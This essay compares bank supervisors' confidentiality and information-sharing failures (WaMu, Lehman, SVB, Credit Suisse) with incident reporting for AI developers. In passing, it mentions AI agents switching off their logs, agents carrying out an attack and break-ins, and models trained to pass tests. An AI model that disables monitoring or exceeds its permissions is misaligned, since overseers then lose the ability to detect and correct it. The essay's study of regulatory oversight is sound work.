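The EU Court of Justice has limited how much of a supervisor's file counts as confidential. Ewald Baumeister had invested with Phoenix Kapitaldienst, a German firm that turned out to be running a fraud and became insolvent in 2005. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, refused his request for documents about the firm, including an audit report and internal memos.

In June 2018 the Court ruled in case C-15/16 that information held by a supervisor is confidential only if it is non-public and its release is likely to harm the company that supplied it, a third party, or the proper functioning of supervision. Authorities must judge this at the time of the request, regardless of how they classified the document when they received it.

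The Court presumes that business secrets are historical once they are at least five years old, so they generally lose their protection. A company can still keep them confidential by showing that they remain essential to its commercial position or someone else's. The presumption doesn't cover information that is confidential for other reasons, such as a supervisor's methods. The case concerned an EU law on investment firms, but that law's secrecy rule closely resembles Article 53.

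Five years is much shorter than the 25 that American bank regulators proposed, but still too long for a warning. The first part of the ruling could help sooner, because the Court's reasoning suggests that a description of a fault was never confidential if a supervisor could share it without harming anyone or weakening supervision. A note that an agent had switched off its logs might pass this test if readers couldn't trace the note to A. But the AI Act has its own confidentiality rule, which the Court might read differently.

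### Do supervisors share least when a bank is failing?

Supervisors have an incentive to share less as a bank gets weaker. Suppose a bank has €10 billion in cash, including €4 billion in a foreign subsidiary, and needs €8 billion to survive the week. If the host supervisor learns how weak the bank is, it may order the subsidiary to keep its cash so that local depositors can be repaid. The rest of the group then has only €6 billion and fails. The home supervisor might therefore delay telling the host, and a host that expects this may give that order at the first rumour of trouble.

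BCCI fits this argument fairly well. The Bank of England kept information from the Federal Reserve while trying to save BCCI, and *The Regulators* attributes this to fear of endangering the rescue. But Luxembourg did learn of the auditors' findings, and the Federal Reserve wasn't a member of the college. Long before BCCI was close to collapse, American agencies also failed several times to share information with each other. Those failures involved no conflict between countries, and carelessness and divided responsibility seem to explain them better.

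Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch financial group, came close to collapse in September 2008. On 28 September the Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg governments agreed to invest €11.2 billion, each supporting the bank on its own territory. The joint rescue ended on 3 October, when the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. Belgium soon arranged to sell most of its part of the bank to BNP Paribas.

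A Basel Committee working group reviewed the Fortis case in 2010 and found that Belgian and Dutch supervisors had long shared information but interpreted it differently and disagreed about how urgent the situation was. So the two countries' interests did diverge, but a lack of communication between their supervisors doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

The conflict was even sharper in Iceland. Hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers had Icesave accounts at Landsbanki. The bank ran these accounts through branches, so Iceland's supervisor was mainly responsible for checking that it was sound. When Landsbanki failed in October 2008, Iceland moved domestic deposits into a new bank and left the foreign branches' deposits in the failed one. On 7 October Iceland's finance minister told Alistair Darling, Britain's Chancellor, that Iceland was guaranteeing deposits at branches in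 Iceland. The next day Britain froze Landsbanki's British assets under an anti-terrorism law.

Britain reacted to what it had heard in just the way a home supervisor might fear when deciding whether to share bad news. The three cases support the claim that a failing bank divides its supervisors, but only BCCI offers clear evidence that an authority withheld information for this reason. The cases also suggest that sharing more information would not have been enough, because the authorities had not agreed on who would bear the losses.

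Since November 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, so a group like Fortis would now have one main supervisor in all three countries. Colleges remain important for banks that also operate outside the euro area. The 2023 rescue of Credit Suisse was a much larger test of international crisis planning.

AI regulators could face a similar conflict. A government that hosts a frontier developer might hesitate to tell other countries about a severe failure if they could respond by banning the developer's models. It might share minor failures freely, which would distort other regulators' evidence in the same way as companies' choices about what to disclose.

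### One bank at a time

Even a college whose members share everything may miss a fault that several banks have in common. Suppose banks A and B have the same fault. A's college consists of British, American and Japanese supervisors, and B's consists of American, French and Canadian ones. Only the American supervisor belongs to both colleges, so only it can learn of the fault at both banks and notice the match.

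The American supervisor could ask B how it would notice a gap in its logs, since the Basel principles allow members to use confidential information for supervision. But if it had learned of A's fault from the British supervisor, it would have to seek that supervisor's agreement before telling the French supervisor why it was asking. It would also have to remember A's case when B's college met, perhaps months later and with different staff present.

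The Basel principles touch on this problem once, where they note that a college may identify risks at one bank that could affect other institutions. Another Basel Committee document suggests that comparing a bank with similar banks could support a joint risk assessment. Neither document sets up a regular way for one bank's college to warn another's.

In the EU, the European Banking Authority can partly fill this gap because it takes part in many colleges, and lead supervisors must send it information particularly relevant to consistent supervision. It could notice that two colleges were discussing the same weakness and suggest that supervisors ask other banks a common set of questions. If each AI developer had its own college, a member would similarly need to take part in many of them to notice shared weaknesses.

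## What investigations of bank failures found about information sharing

Investigators of a failed bank can usually read the supervisors' emails and examination reports, which the public never sees while the bank is open. They can therefore distinguish three faults that look alike from outside: the supervisor could not get the information it needed, it had the information but did not pass it to another authority that could have used it, or it had everything it needed and did not act.

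New powers to demand or share information can fix only the first two problems. If a regulator already knew that developer B had the same fault as A and delayed acting, those powers would not have protected B's customers. In practice the problems overlap, as they did at BCCI, and investigators have to judge which did the most harm.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a savings bank with $307 billion in assets, collapsed on 25 September 2008, and this remains the largest bank failure in US history. Its primary supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a federal agency for savings banks. The FDIC, which insured the deposits, estimated in 2008 that liquidating WaMu would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty its insurance fund. JPMorgan Chase bought the bank the day it failed, so the fund lost nothing.

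How the two agencies dealt with each other is a main subject of *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010), by the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General. Inspectors general are internal watchdogs with a legal right to their agencies' records. For this evaluation, they read supervisory files from 2003 to 2008, including internal emails, and interviewed current and former officials.

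The FDIC had one examiner assigned to WaMu full-time. Under a 2002 agreement, it needed OTS's permission to send any others, and it first had to show that WaMu posed a high risk. The inspectors general called this circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

The test also depended on OTS's own opinion. US supervisors give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A rating of 3 or worse counted as heightened risk. The FDIC could also cite worsening conditions at a bank, but OTS officials thought this too required a rating of 3. OTS rated WaMu 2 until February 2008, which made it harder for the FDIC to check whether that rating was right.

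The FDIC asked for access every year from 2005 to 2008:

- In 2005 OTS agreed, but kept the FDIC away from the subprime lending of an affiliate, Long Beach Mortgage.
- In 2006 OTS refused. Two months later, after officials in Washington had taken up the dispute, it let the FDIC's dedicated examiner work at WaMu whenever OTS's own team was there.
- In 2007 OTS agreed, but would not let the FDIC read WaMu's home-loan files. The FDIC was worried that OTS had not reviewed them properly. Lax lending standards later contributed significantly to the failure.
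- In 2008 OTS agreed, but complained that nine FDIC examiners were a lot.

The FDIC also gave WaMu an internal grade from A to E for the risk it posed to the insurance fund.

| Date | OTS's rating (1 to 5) | FDIC's internal grade (A to E) | Risk category for insurance premiums |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2003 to January 2004 | 2 | B | Lowest |
| July 2004 to March 2007 | 2 | B/C | Lowest |
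| June to December 2007 | 2 | C | Lowest |
| March 2008 | 3 | D | Second lowest |
| June 2008 | 3 | E | Second lowest |

The FDIC's rules tied WaMu's premiums to its CAMELS rating and capital, so the FDIC's own growing concern about the bank had no effect on what it charged.

The two agencies disagreed less than the table suggests. Until 2008 the FDIC agreed that WaMu deserved a rating of 2, because borrowers were still repaying the risky loans. The FDIC had warned in a mid-2005 report that poor underwriting could cause trouble in a downturn. It might have learned from the loan files how poor the underwriting was, but it already knew about the main risk and did not treat it as urgent.

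The FDIC and OTS first disagreed about WaMu's rating in May 2008, when the FDIC thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. In August the FDIC sent OTS a written case for lowering the rating to 4. In September OTS's chief operating officer replied that the two agencies' regional staff should finish discussing it first. Both agencies lowered the rating to 4 on 18 September, a week before the bank failed. The FDIC had the power to take enforcement action itself, but it decided that persuading OTS would be easier, because it would normally have had to give OTS 60 days to act and then win a vote on a board that included OTS's director.

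OTS is much harder to defend because it had full access. Its examiners repeatedly reported the same lending weaknesses and relied largely on WaMu's own system to track whether the bank had fixed them. In March 2008, OTS asked WaMu's board for a resolution to correct the bank's problems, let WaMu draft it, and accepted a version that covered only short-term cash. The inspectors general thought OTS should have taken formal action sooner, but admitted they could only speculate about whether this would have saved the bank.

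They recommended letting the FDIC examine large banks without first proving that the banks were in danger. The FDIC expected to have new agreements by the end of 2010. In July of that year, its board approved a revised agreement with the other federal bank regulators, which broadened its right to examine large banks. The same month, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished OTS.

### Lehman Brothers

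Lehman Brothers was an investment bank, so bank supervisors had no authority over it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, supervised the whole group under a voluntary programme for investment banks. After another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly collapsed in March 2008, staff from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York joined the SEC in monitoring Lehman on site every day. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

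The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why Lehman Brothers failed. He could subpoena witnesses and documents, and he had 25 million documents to sort through. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) sets out his findings in nine volumes.

Investigators examined Lehman's liquidity pool, the cash and easily sold assets it was supposed to have available in an emergency. Shortly before it collapsed, Lehman reported a pool of $41 billion, but it had already pledged more than $15 billion of this to others, according to Courthouse News. Over a third of the pool was therefore of little use in a run. Lehman had not told its board that billions in the pool served as collateral for its clearing banks and other firms, according to Risk.net's *Lehman board was kept in the dark about dwindling liquidity*.

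The two agencies had other evidence that Lehman might not survive a run. *A few words on Lehman* (The Baseline Scenario, 2010) quotes a passage of the report that says the SEC left it to the New York Fed to design tougher stress tests. The New York Fed wrote two scenarios, "Bear Stearns" and the milder "Bear Stearns Light". Lehman failed both, then failed another round with new assumptions. Lehman also ran its own tests on similar assumptions and passed. Valukas found no sign that any agency required Lehman to act on the results.

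Valukas also blamed a "lack of cooperation" between the agencies. Courthouse News reported that he thought the SEC had the authority to act but not the skill, while the Federal Reserve had the skill but not the authority. He believed that concerns would have come up earlier if the agencies had communicated better, before officials had to deal with everything in one weekend in September.

That is plausible for the pledged assets, where an agency that understood the problem needed to alert the one that could give Lehman orders. It is less convincing for the stress tests, because the SEC had asked for the scenarios and could have asked how Lehman did on them.

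Lehman's executives told Valukas that they had given the government full financial information and that it never raised significant objections. Yves concludes in *NY Fed Under Geithner Implicated in Lehman Accounting Fraud Allegation* that the authorities could see what Lehman was doing. Perhaps they could, but executives who might face lawsuits had a strong reason to say they had disclosed everything. Even if they did hand over thousands of figures honestly, regulators may not have noticed which ones mattered.

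The SEC and the Federal Reserve had signed an agreement to share information that July, two months before the bankruptcy. Eleven days after the bankruptcy, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the supervision programme. He said voluntary regulation did not work, partly because firms' ability to opt out weakened the programme's mandate. METR's pilot gave AI companies a similar right to leave. Dodd-Frank later created a council where the heads of the US financial regulators share information about risks to the whole financial system.

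### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had enough authority and information. SVB lent to technology start-ups and took deposits from them, and 94% of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit. In March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

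Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a staff review of the agency's own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The staff had access to the agency's confidential files, and Barr published the review seven weeks after the bank failed. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated SVB's vulnerabilities as the bank grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found.

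The Federal Reserve had issued 54 supervisory findings to SVB's parent group since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. That was three times the average for similar banks, according to CCUL, a credit union association. Six findings from November 2021 were about how SVB managed its liquidity. Supervisors downgraded its management in August 2022 and began drafting an informal enforcement agreement, which they had not finished when the bank failed seven months later.

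With its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve released more than two dozen confidential supervisory documents, including examination results and letters to the bank. It had the discretion to publish them earlier, but customers and investors saw them only after the bank failed. Publishing them in 2022 might have forced the bank's managers to act, but it might also have started the run a year early, since so many depositors stood to lose money.

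The Federal Reserve's inspector general did a separate review, which the law requires when a failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount. The resulting *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended, among other things, guidance that makes examiners consider future risks as well as a bank's current financial figures. The inspectors general who studied WaMu had made much the same complaint 13 years earlier, when they found that ratings stayed good until the losses occurred.

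Michelle Bowman, then a Federal Reserve governor, said in October 2023 that the internal reviews had "not reached entirely consistent conclusions", according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed’s Bowman seeks third-party review of bank failure response* (2023). After succeeding Barr, she hired a consulting firm, Starling, to conduct another review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes Barr's review as rushed and limited in scope.

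Bowman (2026) announced Starling's first results in September in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. Fed staff "knew, or should have known" about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed, according to *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026). Starling blamed a culture in which examiners thought doing nothing was safer for them than acting and being wrong. It was also unclear who had the authority to decide.

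Both reviews concluded that supervisors were too slow, but they disagree about why. Barr's review partly blamed a less assertive approach to supervision and the looser rules for large regional banks that followed a 2018 law. Bowman said the rule changes had not delayed supervisors. Neither leader was neutral, because Barr had run supervision for the eight months before SVB failed and Bowman had voted for the looser rules. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators also questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, who was in charge of supervision when the Federal Reserve adopted those rules.

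The new review has added little evidence so far. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the review's initial findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. The Federal Reserve did not release Starling's full report with the speech.

It did announce a change that fits the diagnosis, requiring examination teams to send the heads of supervision a monthly report on any issue where they were unsure whether to act. If examiners had flagged SVB's liquidity this way in early 2022, a senior official would at least have had to choose between acting and waiting. Bowman has also cut the supervision division by about 30%, and in testimony published on 30 November she linked the restructuring to the review, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

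### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had to merge with its rival UBS in an emergency deal on 19 March 2023. That June, parliament set up a commission of inquiry, its strongest investigative tool. Federal authorities cannot withhold secret documents from such a commission. Its 14 members held more than sixty hearings, according to The Swiss Times' *CS-PUK report will point the way for further bank regulation*. The commission published its report 21 months after the merger (Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Commission, 2024).

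The Swiss parliamentary inquiry into the Credit Suisse crisis attributed it to years of mismanagement at the bank. The inquiry also found shortcomings in how authorities shared information, and it criticised the Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) for relaxing the bank's capital requirements and supervising it ineffectively. But it did not find that official misconduct had caused the crisis, and it credited the authorities with preventing a global one, according to a statement from the Swiss Parliament (2024).

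Some of the information did not get past the most senior officials. Daily Sabah reported that Ueli Maurer, the finance minister until the end of 2022, and Thomas Jordan, then head of the central bank, had set up informal "non-meetings" about Credit Suisse outside the normal crisis bodies. The commission also questioned how much Maurer had told his successor, Karin Keller-Sutter, who took over less than three months before the merger.

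Maurer told the commission that he had feared damaging leaks. The fear was reasonable, since clients had withdrawn more than 100 billion francs in the last quarter of 2022 after rumours about the bank. But keeping information from colleagues to prevent leaks also leaves them less prepared. As at BCCI, the authorities found it hardest to share information when the bank was most fragile.

Better information sharing would probably have done more to improve the crisis planning than to change the bank. FINMA had known about the bank's problems for years. According to its own account, published in December 2023, it carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high or critical risks. FINMA argued that it lacked the tools to make the bank change, and asked for powers to fine banks and hold individual managers responsible.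 That argument is fair on the bank's conduct but weaker on capital, where the commission was criticising FINMA's own decision.

The commission recommended that crisis bodies receive information in good time and that departing ministers follow a formal handover process, according to finews.asia's *The PUK's Recommendations*. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed stricter capital rules for UBS and stronger powers for FINMA.

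### How much post-mortems can teach

| Bank | Could not obtain information | Had it but did not share it | Had it but did not act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Mutual | FDIC, which could not read the home-loan files | OTS, which restricted the FDIC's access | OTS, and to a lesser extent the FDIC |
| Lehman Brothers | Disputed; executives said they disclosed everything | The SEC and the New York Fed, which cooperated poorly | Both agencies, after Lehman failed the stress tests |
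| Silicon Valley Bank | Little sign of this | Little sign of this | Federal Reserve |
| Credit Suisse | Little sign of this | Finance ministry and central bank, which met informally | FINMA, which said it lacked the powers |

Failure to act is the only fault that appears in all four cases. The investigators' methods may exaggerate this pattern, so it does not show that access and sharing hardly matter. They worked largely from supervisors' files, which contain many written warnings. A problem that no supervisor heard about does not appear in those files, and investigators may never learn of it unless they also search the bank's own records, as Valukas did.

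Still, outsiders could not have told these faults apart without the power to read confidential files and emails. After WaMu's collapse, the public could see that two agencies had supervised a bank that failed. The inspectors general showed that one agency had kept the other from reading the loan files, and that the second agency had privately graded the bank D in March 2008 while charging it premiums meant for a much safer bank.

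The reports come too late for many of the banks that could use them. Those on WaMu, Lehman and Credit Suisse took between 18 and 21 months. If A's fault had caused a disaster in January and investigators had taken 18 months to explain it, their explanation would have come a year after B's accident. The Federal Reserve reviewed SVB's failure much faster by narrowing the scope of its review. Even that was too late for Signature Bank, which regulators closed two days after SVB, and for First Republic, which failed three days after the review came out.

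Investigators also study failures far more often than survivors. Suppose four banks out of 100 fail, and investigators find weak liquidity planning at three of the four. It looks like a cause. Whether it is one depends on the other 96 banks, as these two invented industries show:

| Industry | Banks with weak planning that failed | Banks with sound planning that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak planning is uncommon | 3 of 20 (15%) | 1 of 80 (about 1%) |
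| Weak planning is common | 3 of 75 (4%) | 1 of 25 (4%) |

Weak planning makes failure about 12 times as likely in the first industry and no more likely in the second, yet the four post-mortems would be identical. The Federal Reserve's comparison of SVB's open findings with its peers' average is a start, but the average does not show whether other banks with 31 open findings survived. Investigators compared WaMu with IndyMac, another savings bank that OTS had rated 2 until shortly before it collapsed. That suggests a pattern in OTS's ratings, but because both banks failed, the comparison cannot show how often banks with similar weaknesses and the same rating survived. A horizontal review could, because it includes healthy banks.

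US law adds to this selection by requiring an inspector general's review only when a failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount. WaMu was the largest bank failure in the country's history, but it cost the fund nothing, so the inspectors general investigated it by choice. A near miss like A's would not require a review either.

Hindsight is harder to correct for, because an investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the three warnings that mattered from hundreds that did not. In a July 2026 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Bowman pointed out that dozens of open findings had not made the supervision of SVB effective. The most dangerous item can even get lost in a long list. FDIC examiners made a related defence over WaMu, saying that nobody could have predicted how suddenly the mortgage market would shut down.

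A finding that staff "knew, or should have known" about SVB's weaknesses can depend heavily on hindsight. It also leaves unclear whether staff failed to act on what they knew or failed to find or understand something, which better data or training might fix. Judgments recorded at the time are the best protection against hindsight. The FDIC's quarterly grades for WaMu are good evidence because examiners wrote them before anyone knew what would happen. An AI regulator that graded developers regularly would leave similar evidence for its own investigators.

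The value of a post-mortem depends on who sets its questions and who can publish the answers. The strongest of these investigators were backed by a court or a parliament. METR and Redwood, by contrast, could pursue only the questions in their agreement with OpenAI. Public authorities can also restrict publication. According to Once, Starling's co-founder said the firm was "unable" to share its full report on SVB unless its client, the Federal Reserve, authorised it. The Swiss commission could see every secret document it wanted, but it has sealed its own files for 50 years.

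## Does confidentiality make companies more candid?

Regulators who keep findings secret usually say they would learn less if they disclosed them. In 1999 Andrew Hove, then vice chairman of the FDIC, told Congress that banks need to know their supervisors will keep information "in the strictest confidence" (quoted in Berlin 2015, *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*).

The argument for confidentiality is that companies know more about their own failures than a regulator does, and that disclosure harms them. Companies will report less if the regulator can share its findings, and the regulator will then know less than it would under secrecy. If this is right, a rule that let a regulator tell developer B about developer A's January fault might stop A from reporting it.

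Companies usually know more about their AI failures than outsiders do, but they can't disclose failures they haven't noticed, even in confidence. Hugging Face detected the July attack a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic found one of its break-ins only while gathering material for METR.

### How publication makes honesty more expensive

Prescott (2008), then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, modelled the rest of the argument in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* He began by asking why supervisors shouldn't publish the results of bank examinations, since the examinations are expensive and investors would find the results useful.

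In *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, Prescott and Slivinski (2009) explain without mathematics why publishing a supervisor's findings can make banks less candid. A supervisor can't see everything in a bank, so it relies partly on what the bank provides. A bank that admits to a problem has to deal with the supervisor's response, and with the market's too if the supervisor publishes its findings. Healthy banks don't mind this, but weak banks, which the supervisor most needs to hear from, become reluctant to talk.

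A simplified version shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer finds a fault and must decide whether to tell its regulator. The repairs that the regulator demands will cost it r. If the regulator publishes the finding, lost customers will cost it another m. If the developer hides the fault, the regulator finds out anyway with probability p and adds a penalty F. Honesty then costs r + m, while concealment costs p × (r + m + F) on average. A developer that cares only about money will be honest if:

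F ≥ (r + m) × (1 − p) / p

Under secrecy, m is zero. The table assumes that repairs cost $2 million and lost customers $6 million.

| Chance that the regulator detects a hidden fault (illustrative) | Penalty needed under secrecy | Penalty needed under publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | $6 million | $24 million |
| 50% | $2 million | $8 million |
| 80% | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| 100% | None | None |

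If the penalty stays at $10 million, the regulator has to catch 17% of hidden faults to keep developers honest when disclosures are secret, and 44% when they are published. Publication would therefore require many more inspections, or better ones.

The last row of the table matters most, because it shows that Prescott's conclusion depends on the regulator being unable to verify what companies tell it. If an examiner is certain to find the gap in A's logs, A gains nothing by hiding it, whoever reads the findings later. But an examiner would probably miss a gap that A's own engineer spotted by luck. OpenAI had much less chance of hiding an attack that Hugging Face had already announced. So a promise of secrecy should increase candor most for near misses inside a company and very little for accidents with outside victims. The American incident laws do almost the opposite. They exempt compulsory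 reports of deaths and catastrophes from public-records requests, although newspapers would cover most such events anyway, and do much less to encourage reports like A's.

Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt, two financial economists, reply to Prescott in *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). They point out that in his model banks have reasons to mislead supervisors even when ratings are secret, so supervisors need penalties either way. The model also leaves out the benefits of publishing ratings, such as pressure from investors on a badly run bank. Where those benefits exist, Mehran and Spatt would publish the ratings and raise the penalties for lying.

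This is a good answer if the regulator can impose large enough penalties. New York can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first failure to report, which is probably trivial compared with the business it could lose from bad publicity. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is a more serious threat, so the AI Office should have less need to promise confidentiality to get candid reports.

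Neither side has much data. Mehran and Spatt note that only agency staff can study confidential examination ratings, which keeps most of the evidence on whether confidentiality works from outside researchers. They call the fear that disclosure would cause bank runs "likely a myth", because two leaks in 2023 and 2024 caused none. But by their account, one of those leaks revealed that 11 of 22 large banks had a mediocre rating for operational risk and governance. That total gave depositors little reason to withdraw money from any particular bank.

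Prescott also argues that a supervisor who wants to keep ratings secret has to prohibit banks from publishing them. Healthy banks would publish their ratings if they could, and by the unravelling argument outsiders would soon suspect any bank that didn't. A weak bank would then face the market's reaction even if the supervisor published nothing. This is a reason to stop a US bank from releasing even a favourable report.

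The right to withhold a bad review encourages candour most when outsiders can't tell whether a company has received one. AI evaluation agreements generally let companies publish good reviews. If outsiders come to assume that a company that publishes nothing got a bad review, the right to withhold it will do little to make companies more candid.

### When outsiders can see the regulator's response

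Prescott assumed that a supervisor's orders stay secret along with its findings, but orders often can't be kept secret. If a regulator made A withdraw its agent, A's customers would notice.

Berlin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, models a regulator whose orders are public. In the model, a weak bank should raise more capital, but the regulator can do no worse to one that lies than make it raise that capital, so the bank loses nothing by lying. To make honesty worthwhile, the regulator has to let some banks that admit weakness operate without the extra capital, which economists call forbearance. If the regulator catches 70% of lies and lets apparently strong banks operate without extra capital, a lying bank avoids raising capital 30% of the time, so an honest weak bank must avoid it at least as often. An AI regulator might have to do something similar, such as leaving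 A's agent running while A repaired its monitoring.

In this model, weak banks stop telling the truth if the regulator publishes everything. The regulator then has to examine every bank, and it makes even strong banks raise capital when an examination is inconclusive. If examinations are perfect, publication differs from secrecy only in requiring more examinations. But if examinations are poor, secrecy requires so much forbearance that publication may be better.

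This result conflicts with the usual defense of secrecy, which treats a regulator's ignorance as a reason for it. AI regulators have fairly poor tests, so by Berlin's reasoning they may have more reason to publish than bank supervisors do. However, the result depends on penalties being weak. Berlin finds that if the regulator could impose very large penalties, it could secure honesty while giving up almost nothing, and secrecy would always be better. His model doesn't include the pressure on managers that Mehran and Spatt hope for.

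All these models also leave out other companies with the same fault. Suppose developers find ten faults, and each is also present at two other developers. Under complete secrecy, the regulator hears about all ten but warns nobody. If sharing reduces the number of reports to six, the regulator can send 12 warnings. This slightly overstates the benefit of sharing, since a regulator that knew about all ten could send examiners to ask other developers pointed questions. Still, a modest loss of candour may be worth accepting if the remaining reports reach someone who can use them.

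### Costs that have little to do with candour

Goldstein and Sapra favour publishing stress-test results, but want regulators to do it carefully, for the banks' sake. The main benefits they see are that investors can put pressure on risky banks sooner and officials can't quietly spare a weak one. To show the harm opacity can do, they cite American savings banks in the 1980s, which valued their mortgages at the original prices as interest rates rose. Market values would arguably have exposed the losses much earlier, when resolving them would have cost the public less.

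They also describe four costs of publication, none of which is Prescott's. The table adds his and Berlin's for comparison.

| Cost of publishing or of secrecy | Would it remain if the regulator could verify everything? | Possible equivalent in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing makes companies less honest (Prescott) | No | A hides its near miss |
| Secrecy requires leniency towards honest companies (Berlin) | No | A's agent keeps running during repairs |
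| Publishing stops weak banks from insuring each other | Yes | Little, since developers don't depend on such insurance |
| Publishing encourages banks to prepare for the test | Yes | Developers train models to pass |
| Publishing makes investors overreact to uncertain results | Yes | Customers abandon a developer over one noisy test |
| Publishing gives traders less reason to do their own research, so regulators learn less from prices | Mostly no, as the regulator would have little left to learn | Outside researchers run fewer tests |

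Disclosure can stop banks from insuring each other. Suppose a bank avoids a crisis only if its assets are worth at least 1, and five banks have assets worth 1.4, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the regulator discloses nothing, pooling risks can't save all five, because their average is only 0.86. If it publishes every figure, the three weak banks can't find partners. But if it identifies only the weakest bank, the other four can pool, because their average is exactly 1. Goldstein and Sapra draw on a model in which this kind of partial disclosure is best in bad times and no disclosure is best in good times.

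They generally prefer aggregate results to results for each bank. If a regulator must publish bad news about a named bank, they say it should also announce credible remedies at the same time. An AI regulator could likewise publish A's fault together with the repair. Aggregate results are less useful for AI failures, because B needs to know what went wrong, not just how often.

### Evidence from aviation and hospitals

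Aviation offers some evidence that people report more freely when they feel safe, but confidentiality is only part of the reason they feel safe. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs and the FAA pays for. NASA has no power to punish them, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will still generally waive a fine or licence suspension for someone who filed a report within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person had not committed another in the previous five years.

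This makes it hard to say how much of the system's success comes from confidentiality. A pilot who suspects that a controller saw the mistake has good reason to file even without caring much about privacy. We can't settle the question by counting reports either, because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

NASA also publishes many of the reports after removing the names. Its example therefore supports promising to protect the person who reports, which is much narrower than promising to keep the whole finding secret. In AI, the system would be easiest to copy for individual employees. The engineer who noticed the gap in A's logs would benefit from immunity and may have less to lose than A if others hear about the fault. Removing names would also hide the engineer better than it would hide A, although A's managers might guess who wrote the report.

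*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries. It finds that few try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals tend to require opposite designs. People won't volunteer reports to a regulator if they expect it to fine them. The paper suggests that AI may need separate systems for the two purposes. The FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

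Reports of bird strikes offer a test of whether publicity discourages reporting. In 2009 the FAA proposed keeping its database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife from the public, arguing that publicity would discourage reports. After objections, it opened the database instead. A 2015 study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft were reaching the FAA's reporting systems. Publicity didn't ruin this system, but a bird strike is rarely anyone's fault. Several groups may also know about the same collision. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%, so an airline that didn't report a collision couldn't be sure that nobody else would.

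The evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can send reports of medical errors to patient safety organisations (PSOs), outside bodies that analyse them and advise on prevention. The law keeps this material confidential and generally bars its use in lawsuits. *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019), a report by the US health department's inspector general, found that more than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with a PSO and nearly all of those considered it valuable, but many others had stayed out despite the legal protection.

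One PSO, CHPSO, had collected more than 2.6 million reports by the end of 2019, including 375,472 that year. Membership is free for members of the California Hospital Association, which may explain the volume as much as confidentiality does. The national database that pools PSO records relies on voluntary contributions and published its first figures only in 2019, 14 years after Congress passed the law. A later HHS OIG brief, *The PSO Program*, still described barriers to progress nationwide.

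A July 2025 report by the HHS inspector general also found that hospitals had failed to capture half of the events in which patients came to harm. Promising confidentiality cannot make a hospital report an event that its staff never recorded. Many AI failures may similarly go unreported because no one recorded them.

The hospital and aviation systems both suggest that legal protection can help people to report, though neither isolates the effect of that protection. They offer little support for letting a company decide afterwards who may see its report. People who report to ASRS, the aviation system, accept from the start that NASA may publish an anonymous version, and they can't withdraw it later because it is embarrassing.

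### Matching the protection to the reason

A company may want to withhold information to protect trade secrets or people's privacy, to keep attackers from learning something dangerous, or to avoid lawsuits or embarrassment. A single right to redact "confidential information" covers most of these reasons, so narrower protections would allow more disclosure.

| Reason for withholding | Narrowest protection that answers it | What another regulator could still receive |
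| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade secrets | Redact the valuable method; restrict who sees the rest | Everything it needs, if it can protect trade secrets |
| Legal liability | Bar use of the report in court, but not of the underlying evidence | Everything, with the same bar on use |
| Security-sensitive detail | Delay publication until a fix exists; restrict circulation until then | Everything it needs, through a secure channel |
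| Personal data | Remove or mask it before the report circulates | Nearly everything |
| Embarrassment | Omit the company's name from published accounts of voluntary reports | Everything, including the name |

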